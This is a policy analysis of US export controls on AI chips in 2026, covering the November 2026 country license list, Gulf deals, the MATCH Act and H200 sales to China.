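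The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

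The license requirement for the five countries does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files the required reports. Since 2023, having a Chinese parent has had the opposite effect, making a license necessary in places where other buyers needed none.

One practical argument for this exclusion is that US authorities can more easily demand records from a parent company in Seattle, fine it or prosecute its executives than they could with an independent operator in Jakarta. US cloud companies also stand to lose a lot of business if they break the rules. Still, a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to how it will behave. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singaporean and US authorities are both scrutinizing Super Micro, a US server supplier.

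The grounds for choosing these five countries are hard to assess. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule does not give the evidence for each country. Singapore and Malaysia have large data center industries and are at the center of current investigations into diverted chips, so their inclusion is unsurprising, but the case for Brazil is less obvious. Without evidence specific to its country, a government that wants to leave the list has to guess what to change.

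BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments. Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027, but the license requirement took effect on publication, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to comply, a period that some news reports wrongly said applied to exporters.

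Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar ones for companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was describing limits on exporting chips made in Malaysia, not licenses to ship Nvidia accelerators into the country, so it is unclear how far Malaysia's acceptance extends. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules without proper records of who buys chips in the country, as reported in CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

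### Four buyers

Suppose four companies want to buy H100s. A French cloud company wants 5,000 for a data center near Lyon. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company wants 1,000 for a site in Johor. A US company wants 10,000 for its site in Singapore. A Brazilian startup with Brazilian owners wants 500 for a data center in São Paulo. None plans to resell the chips or rent them to Chinese customers. The table shows what each method alone would require.

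| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Ownership test (since 2023) | Country list of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cloud company, in France | No license, no cap | No license | No license |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | License, with a presumption of denial | License | License |
| US company's site in Singapore | License, counted toward Singapore's cap unless the company is a validated end user | No license | No license if the seller files reports |
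| Brazilian startup | No license, because the order is small | No license | License |

The Chinese subsidiary needs a license under all three methods, though the November 2026 list would require one only because the subsidiary is in Malaysia. If the Chinese company moved the project to the Philippines, only the ownership test would require a license.

The US company gains most from the rule change. Its 10,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 158 million, which would have used a fifth of Singapore's cap under the AI Diffusion Rule. It could have avoided the cap by becoming a validated end user, but according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that status had its own limits, tied to the company's worldwide computing capacity. Under the November 2026 rule, it can buy any number of chips for the site.

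The Brazilian startup is worse off. Its 500 chips have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, less than a third of the yearly limit under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. With that exception gone, it needs a license for even a single H100. For a small buyer in one of the five countries, the AI Diffusion Rule was the more lenient of the two, despite its reputation for treating friendly countries with suspicion.

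### Which allies each method spares, and which buyers it misses

The ownership test places by far the lightest burden on allies. It requires no license for sales to a buyer unless the buyer has a parent in Macau or an embargoed country, although every seller still has to find out who owns its customers. But the test depends on formal ownership, so a Chinese developer can pay an independent company in Singapore to buy and run the chips on its behalf. The sale passes because the buyer's ultimate parent is in Singapore. Garekar reports that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia, and that such data centers could legally supply computing to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the November 2026 rule. A buyer can also lie about its owners.

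A license requirement for the whole of Singapore deals with some of this. The independent buyer now has to be named in a license application, so BIS can examine the deal before the chips leave the factory instead of relying on the seller's judgment. However, honest buyers have to apply too. Malaysia alone has to notify 117 approved data center projects of the new requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), though US-owned projects among them may qualify for the exclusion. An intermediary can also avoid the application by setting up in a country that is not on the list. The Secretary of Commerce can then add that country, but probably only after some chips have arrived.

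The AI Diffusion Rule would have left fewer such places, because it covered the whole middle tier. But an intermediary could still have split its purchases among ten shell companies, each ordering 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, and obtained 17,000 chips a year without using any of the national cap. It could also have bought through a company in the top tier, which had no cap.

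The November 2026 list restricts European buyers much less than the AI Diffusion Rule did. A Polish, Portuguese, Swiss or Indian company needs no license to buy for a site at home. But the list includes Thailand and Brazil, which the United States has designated as major non-NATO allies, and Singapore, a close security partner. Group D:4 includes other designated allies in the Gulf, such as Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar.

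The rule can also disadvantage companies from countries that are not on the list. If the French cloud company decided to build in Singapore, it would need a license for every chip, while Amazon or Microsoft could buy the same chips for a site next door without one. Garekar calls this a two-tier environment for data centers in Singapore. Gayed, taking an investor's point of view, counts it as an advantage for US companies in five fast-growing markets. Singapore's government has said it is talking to US authorities about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

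## Agreements with allied and partner governments

Under the "trusted access" that Singapore wants, a buyer or its government would accept safeguards, and the United States would allow chip exports more easily in return. The United States has made similar arrangements with data center operators and with two Gulf states. By contrast, it asks countries that make chips or chipmaking machines to restrict their own companies' sales to China as tightly as it restricts those of US companies.

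### Validated end users

A license normally covers a stated quantity for a stated buyer, so a data center operator that keeps expanding has to keep applying for new ones. Validated end user status replaces these applications with a single review of the buyer. BIS had used the status since 2007, mainly for factories in China and India, and opened it to data centers in October 2024.

An applicant tells BIS who its customers are, how it protects its buildings and networks, and how it will keep forbidden users away from the chips. BIS decides on the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. US officials can inspect the site. An approved operator has to meet security standards, keep a log of its chip inventory and report to BIS twice a year. Its suppliers can then ship to it without individual licenses.

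The program lets BIS study one large operator closely instead of judging dozens of shipments from paperwork. But the operator writes the logs and reports, and a chip could leave the building the day after a report. The program therefore depends on inspections or a technical way to confirm where the chips are.

If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, the status would have been much more valuable. A company from a middle-tier country could have used it to buy about 5.06 billion TPP, or some 320,000 H100s, by the end of 2027. That is more than six times the basic cap for its whole country. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could have used one approval for sites around the world, provided they kept no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any single middle-tier country. The rule also required companies from middle-tier countries to be able to verify that their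 chips had not left the approved country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, calls this the most concrete recent case of BIS tying market access to a security condition.

The United States can also revoke the status. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers, had long used it to bring US equipment into their factories in China. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke their status at the end of the year, and it then gave them annual approvals for 2026. Anyone planning to run a data center for fifteen years has reason to ask how long an approval will last, although this case involved factories rather than data centers.

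Since November 2026, the status has mattered most in countries where chips need a license, including the Gulf states. The exclusion for US-owned buyers does not apply in the Gulf, so even a US cloud company needs a license for a site in Abu Dhabi.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Both countries have capital and cheap energy for data centers, and both have bought a lot of technology from China. The United States has required licenses to export AI chips to either country since 2023, which gives it something to bargain with.

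G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family, used to rely partly on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but said under US pressure that it would remove it. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an assurance agreement the companies developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the two governments announced a partnership that included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to those of the United States and to protect US technology against diversion. Press reports described a plan for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for US companies operating in the Emirates.

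The first approval for G42 itself was much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If each GB300 counts as one B300, with a TPP of about 56,000, each company's limit is almost 2 billion TPP, or two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country through 2027.

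The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them in its announcement. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the announcement whether the terms were stricter or looser than those for validated end users, or what would count as a breach.

Supporters of the Gulf agreements argue that a refusal would have pushed two rich customers toward Chinese suppliers and left the United States without any say over their data centers. Critics worry about putting so much computing in countries with close commercial ties to China, because a prohibited customer could rent it remotely. The United States also has less leverage once the chips arrive, since its main sanction is to withhold the next shipment. Approving 35,000 chips at a time keeps that sanction available, so the small size of the first approvals is probably a better safeguard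 than the promises made in May.

G42 has also proposed an assurance framework for Pax Silica, a US-led group of governments formed in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first members, and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. A common framework could let an operator satisfy several governments with one set of checks, and would spare smaller countries from negotiating their own terms with Washington. But G42 is one of the buyers the framework would assess. The framework would be worth little unless someone independent of the buyers audits compliance and the United States can suspend deliveries if a buyer fails an audit.

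### The Commerce draft of March 2026

The Gulf approvals came out of individual negotiations. In March 2026, news reports described a Commerce Department draft that would have turned this approach into a general rule, with stricter requirements for larger purchases. Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a simple review. Larger clusters would have needed clearance in advance and might have had to admit inspectors. If one company wanted more than about 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have had to make security commitments and invest in AI in the United States.

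By the same arithmetic, 200,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of about 11 billion, or fourteen times the national cap in the AI Diffusion Rule. Very few projects would have reached the top level. The draft would have been more lenient than the AI Diffusion Rule toward big buyers in middle-tier countries, but stricter toward top-tier allies, whose purchases the earlier rule did not cap. The investment requirement also had little to do with diversion, since a government can pay for data centers in the United States and still fail to monitor those in its own country.

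The department withdrew the draft later that month. The November 2026 rule has no equivalent set of graduated government commitments, so a government that wants a very large cluster still has to negotiate without published terms. This lets US officials adapt each deal, but the other government cannot find out in advance what it would have to offer.

### Easier rules for more secure chips

Under the conditional export controls that Burga proposes, the restrictions on a chip would depend on how well its design resists smuggling and misuse, rather than on who is buying it. BIS would announce which security properties qualify a chip for looser restrictions, including properties that no current chip has, and let companies work out how to provide them.

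A proposal from rebuilding.tech would have amended the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. It would have lowered the yearly limit for countries with a high risk of diversion from about 1,700 H100s to about 200, or 3.2 million TPP. Buyers there could still have received the full 1,700 if the chips had a new "High Security" certification. Its list of high-risk countries consists of country groups D:1 and D:4 plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Four of those six countries are on the list that BIS adopted in November 2026.

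To earn the certification, a chip would need at least one of two features. The first would let the exporter and BIS check regularly that the chip has not moved to a forbidden destination, and would qualify under the draft text starting 60 days after publication. The second would make the chip much less useful for forbidden purposes, for example by slowing its links to other chips when an operating license expires, and would qualify after ten months. Either feature would have to resist tampering or show evidence of it, and removing the protection from many chips would have to cost much more than removing it from one. BIS would certify each chip model once and could revoke the certification if someone found a way around the protection.

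Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule that exempted controlled technical data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it well enough. Cloud companies adopted the standard and advertised it. The precedent supports the claim that companies will build security features to gain market access. It is weaker evidence that the features will withstand attack, because a company that encrypts its own data wants the encryption to work, while a smuggler who has the chip can spend months trying to break its protection.

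Burga also assumes that a limit of 200 chips would make large-scale smuggling much harder. The proposal notes that someone can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. To collect 10,000 H100s in a year, a smuggler would need six shell companies under the old limit and fifty under the new one. At $5,000 each, fifty companies cost $250,000, while the chips are worth about $250 million at the price that rebuilding.tech uses, so the registration fees would not deter smugglers. The lower limit would still help if sellers compare their customers' owners, addresses and bank accounts, because fifty buyers would be harder to disguise than six.

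The reward may also be too small. Certification would let a chipmaker sell up to 1,500 more H100s a year, worth about $37.5 million, to each customer in a listed country. That is attractive if the chipmaker has chips to spare. But if customers elsewhere are already waiting for everything it can produce, it loses little money by ignoring the certification and giving up some sales in Malaysia.

Later events have weakened the argument that the proposal is safe more than any other argument for it. Burga designed it to add restrictions on less secure chips while leaving certified ones under the existing limit, so the controls would be no weaker than before even if the security features were easy to defeat. BIS has since repealed the small-order exception, and every H100 for an independent buyer in Malaysia now needs a license. BIS could still use the idea by exempting certified chips from that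 requirement, but this would loosen the controls. A broken security feature would then let through chips that BIS would otherwise have reviewed.

Burga opposes requiring every feature on every exported chip, because some features need years of research, but accepts that it would be reasonable to require location checks that existing chips can perform. Congress may be moving toward such a requirement. The defense bill released on 8 December 2026 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. If the law requires everyone to track their chips, BIS can no longer offer easier exports as a reward for tracking, though it could still reward the more difficult features.

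### What allies can restrict under their own laws

The United States does not make all the machines needed to produce AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japan makes many other essential tools, South Korea makes memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips. If these countries sell China products that US companies are not allowed to sell, US companies lose the business and China still gets the technology.

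In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, which found that allies generally have the legal power to restrict listed goods, including advanced chips and chipmaking tools, but lack close equivalents of the other US instruments. None has a meaningful counterpart to the foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS control goods made abroad with US technology, and none restricts its citizens from helping Chinese chip factories in the way US export controls do.

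Allied export controls grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The most relevant of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds items only by consensus, and Russia is a member. According to CSIS, adding an item can take up to three years even in favorable circumstances, and the arrangement's founding document rules out targeting particular countries.

The table summarizes the powers that Allen and Goldston, who carried out the study, found in each jurisdiction as of March 2025.

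| Jurisdiction | Adding goods to its control list alone | Restricting named foreign companies |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cannot impose semiconductor controls on its members, but lets each member add goods for public security or human rights reasons | Only through sanctions, which need unanimity |
| Netherlands | Yes, used several times since 2023 for chipmaking tools | No export control list of its own |
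| Germany | Yes, with 20 items beyond the international lists | No export control list of its own |
| Japan | Yes, used in 2023 for 23 types of chipmaking tool | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction, with a military list planned |
| South Korea | Possibly, since August 2024, for goods that a smaller group of countries controls; not yet used | A list based on United Nations sanctions |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of chipmaking equipment restricted specifically for China | Yes, through its own entity list |

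Companies can avoid export controls on listed goods by making the goods abroad if the controls don't cover foreign production. When Japan began requiring licenses in 2019 for certain chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no rule covering foreign production based on Japanese technology. Dutch and German controls apply in principle to every destination, and German officials told Allen and Goldston that they would need a sanctions regime to single out one country.

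Governments can also differ in how strictly they apply a license requirement. Japan reportedly chose not to apply a presumption of denial to its 2023 controls on chipmaking tools, while BIS generally applied one to chip licenses for China at the time. The EU can make its members require a license for an item, but a member may approve every application.

Still, according to CSIS, weak laws do not fully explain the gap. The Netherlands and Japan imposed their 2023 controls under existing powers, in Japan's case a 1949 law. Both countries announced the controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Netherlands' in September. Meanwhile, Chinese companies stocked up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The study leaves open whether US diplomacy or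 allied reluctance caused the delay.

### What governments have done since

Among allied and partner governments, Taiwan has gone furthest in restricting Chinese AI and semiconductor companies. Allen and Goldston found in March 2025 that no ally had publicly put export controls on these companies as the United States had. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to its entity list, so Taiwanese companies now need government permission to supply them. Taiwan had a particular reason to act, because in late 2024 researchers found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI chip, although TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

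In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring anyone who exports US-origin AI chips from the country or moves them through it to get a permit and give 30days' notice. The permits cover chips leaving Malaysia, so they don't show how many came in, which helps explain the trade minister's complaint about missing records.

Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it will not let companies use Singapore to evade them by deception. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. This approach does not stop buyers who tell suppliers the true destination.

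Japan's further controls on chipmaking tools and other advanced goods took effect in May 2025. Later that year it tightened its checks on unlisted goods that could be used in conventional weapons. The Dutch government extended its license requirements to measuring and testing equipment in April 2025.

South Korea has been more hesitant. About 60 percent of its chip exports in 2022 went to customers in China, including foreign companies that assemble products there, and both of its large memory makers have factories in China. In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to South Korean high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment because it judged that South Korea had no equivalent controls. Allen and Goldston point out that South Korea might win an exemption by adopting such controls. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan a similar choice.

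### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act concerns the machines that make chips, but it is directly relevant to AI chip controls because a US ban on selling accelerators to China would matter much less if China could make enough good ones itself. Senator Andy Kim, one of the sponsors, said in a statement carried by Manufacturing Dive that controlling advanced chips is critical but that China must also not gain the means to make them.

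Lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the original version gave US agencies 60 days to identify the equipment and factories it would cover, and the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate matching controls with allies. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

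A substitute text drafted for that committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows more time and sets out the mechanism in detail:

- Within 90 days of enactment, US agencies list "chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips. One thing they have to assess is whether China or another country of concern already makes comparable machines in high volume.
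- From the first day, US diplomats ask the governments of supplier countries for two kinds of control: restrictions on selling chokepoint equipment anywhere in China, and a presumption of denial for nearly all supplies to the listed factories. Servicing machines in those factories would also need a license.
- By day 240, the agencies either certify that every supplier country has complied or name those that have not.
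- If they cannot certify this, the Commerce Department imposes US controls on equipment from the countries that have not complied. It can postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.

The United States would lift its controls for an ally that later adopted similar controls of its own, and would reimpose them if the ally weakened those controls. The act would expire after five years.

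The legal basis for controlling a Dutch machine is a very broad definition of US content. The U.S. House of Representatives text drops the EAR's usual minimum share and covers products with any controlled US content, as well as products containing a chip presumably designed or made with US technology or equipment. CSIS observed that a similar 2024 rule treats effectively all chips on earth as US-origin, and a modern lithography machine contains many chips. The Commerce Department could also restrict components. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and the House text lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the parts that agencies should consider.

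ASML has never sold its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, so the dispute is mostly about the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, some of which the Netherlands has restricted since 2023. The act would cover more of them and restrict maintenance of those already in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Restricting maintenance could have a faster effect than restricting sales, because a lack of spare parts may gradually reduce a factory's present output, which sales restrictions leave unchanged.

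On the morning of 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might slip to the following year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which included a new version of the act. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that companies may currently sell to China.

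### The allies' objections and the American reply

The Dutch government objects mainly to the MATCH Act's extraterritorial reach. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", saying each country should set its own export rules. According to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, and said his priority was to get the act out of the defense bill. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through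 consultation.

The sponsors reply that the present arrangement is already unfair to US companies. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the aim as keeping adversaries from buying US or partner-country chokepoint tools that they cannot build themselves. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* of support complains that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools in China while their US competitors cannot. It overstates the difference by saying that those countries have no matching restrictions, since both have required licenses for advanced tools since 2023. The complaint is fairer about older equipment and servicing.

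ASML's commercial interest in China is large but shrinking. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, reports that China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20 percent for 2026. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, October 2026) puts the value of the threatened sales at up to $9 billion, which would be most of the company's business there. But ASML reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion in October because of demand for AI chips. It could probably survive the loss of its Chinese customers, which weakens the economic objection but not the one about sovereignty.

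ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. This is plausible, since a Chinese toolmaker finds customers more easily when ASML cannot serve them. However, China was already subsidizing domestic chipmaking heavily before the 2022 controls, and would not stop if the Netherlands kept selling. Neither side has offered a good estimate of how much faster the rivals would progress without competition from ASML.

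Allies also complain that they cannot predict US policy, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule and the sudden license list of November 2026 support that complaint. The MATCH Act would be more predictable in one respect, because the April text specifies what an ally must adopt, by when, and what happens if it doesn't. US officials respond to the broader complaint by citing how fast the technology changes and China's habit of stockpiling during long negotiations.

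The act would also give Chinese companies time to stockpile. In 2023 they had four to six months to buy before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. The April text would give them eight months, or ten with the extension, though the agencies would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before granting an extension. An ally could prevent stockpiling during this period by introducing temporary license requirements as soon as talks began. The Netherlands has the legal power to do this, but is using diplomacy to try to stop the act. Sjoerdsma planned two days of talks in Washington for the week when the House could vote on the defense bill.

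## Sales to China of chips below the newest generation

The United States loosened one of its own restrictions on sales to China while it was pressing its allies to restrict theirs. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell China certain AI chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The best known is Nvidia's H200, the company's last major model before its Blackwell generation. The law firm Baker McKenzie traces the change to December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

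### Which chips qualify

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table applies both limits to the manufacturers' published figures.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both ceilings |
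|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is about a quarter below each ceiling. The B200 exceeds the TPP ceiling by 71 percent and the memory ceiling by 23 percent, and the later B300 exceeds the TPP ceiling by much more. BIS names the MI325X as an example of a qualifying chip. BIS probably chose the TPP ceiling to fit the MI325X, which is less than half a percent below it.

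A smaller Blackwell chip could pass both tests. The B200 consists of two large dies in one package, so a version with a single die would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. But according to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. BIS also ties the permitted sales of each product to its sales in the United States, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

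The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a shipment directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would be a reexport, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to reexports. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent import duty that Trump imposed the day before the rule took effect. The government probably collects its share through an import duty because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

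BIS also kept its presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can get case-by-case review for H200s sent to Shanghai but not for the same chips sent to Malaysia.

### What the exporter has to certify

For each product, the volume limit allows an exporter to send China and Macau at most half the TPP that US customers have received for use in the United States. If US customers had received 600,000 H200s, China could receive 300,000. The count starts with the product's first commercial shipment in the United States, so the allowance does not shrink when US customers move on to newer chips. The older H100 also falls below both ceilings and would have its own allowance.

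The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. This is easy to show for chips already in a warehouse but harder for new production, because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes. If its lines are full, each wafer of H200s displaces a wafer of other chips. The certification about diverted capacity covers only foundries, although both generations also need high-bandwidth memory, which can be scarce.

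Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample it chooses from each batch. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links to other chips, though the rule sets no limit on the last two.

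The remaining conditions concern the buyer and anyone who rents the chips from it:

- The chips must not be for military or military-intelligence use, and no military user or company on the Entity List may have remote access to them.
- The exporter gives BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and its physical security.
- The exporter lists the intended cloud customers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
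- If the buyer sells cloud computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not pass on model weights (a trained model's parameters) to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

Many Chinese AI companies, including Tencent, which also sells cloud computing, publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. Publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s would appear to break the condition on weights, and BIS could do little about it once they were online.

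Some of these conditions are much easier to verify than others. A US laboratory can establish what a chip is, but the buyer in China supplies most of the information about who will use it. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data center in China.

BIS's screening has also come into question. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office, to assemble H200 servers. The firm had ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted Chinese company. Such ties do not automatically bar a buyer while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, but a single visit would have revealed that the office was empty.

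### Licenses, deliveries and Beijing's response

BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, but few chips shipped at first. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that White House adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

By July the Commerce Department had licensed a broader group of buyers, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He was referring to both mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*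 (2026).

Larger deliveries followed that summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. The 20,000 delivered chips have a combined TPP of about 317 million, or 40 percent of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. If the two companies bought all 200,000 chips they were cleared for, the combined TPP would be four times that cap.

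Beijing was responsible for much of the gap between the number of chips licensed and the number delivered. It approved imports case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*) and wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow. Regulators told companies that they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system but counts as part of China under US export rules. However, Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the 180,000 chips that the two companies had not yet received would need up to 126 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

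### The case for selling

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, Kessler said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters argue that the sales bring in revenue, keep Chinese developers dependent on US technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers.

At $25,000 a chip, sales of 200,000 H200s would bring in $5 billion, though the import duty could raise or lower the price. That is modest compared with Nvidia's revenue of more than $200 billion in its 2026 fiscal year. The larger problem is that the sales add revenue only if Nvidia has spare capacity. If other customers are already waiting for everything it can make, a sale to China mostly replaces another sale, and the exporter could not honestly give the certification about US supply.

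The argument about dependence rests largely on software. Chinese developers who write their programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform have less reason to help improve Huawei's equivalent, and the United States keeps the option of cutting off their supply later. But this leverage works only if China lets itself become dependent, and Beijing's rationing of imports shows that it understands the risk. It had good reason to worry, since Washington had repeatedly restricted the chips that Nvidia designed for China. Chinese companies may still prefer Nvidia, but they cannot import the chips without their government's permission.

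Supporters also expect Chinese chipmakers to grow more slowly if they lose sales to Nvidia, because they would have less money for research and fewer users to find faults in their products. This holds if these companies are short of customers. But if they already sell every accelerator they can make, an H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. James reports that Chinese chips had taken over the domestic market by August 2026. Nvidia could win some of that market back in open competition, but Beijing is restricting imports to prevent this.

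### The case against selling

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, makes the broadest argument against the rule. According to the legal publication Lawfare, he argues that its safeguards will not stop China's AI industry from closing the gap with the United States or China's military from using the chips, and that the United States should ban all AI chip exports to China.

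The added training capacity could be large. At 40 percent of their peak rate, 10,000 H200s can complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in ninety days, three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 100,000 can complete about 3 × 10^26. An H200 also replaces 6.7 H20s, so the buyer needs fewer links between chips and less electricity for the same work.

The best reply is that many of these companies already had such capacity elsewhere. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent large numbers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, including Blackwell models that they could not import. An H200 in Shanghai that replaces a rented B200 in Johor does not add to China's computing power. The remote-access rule has weakened this reply, because if the rule works, Chinese companies will have less computing power abroad and chips delivered to China will add more to the total.

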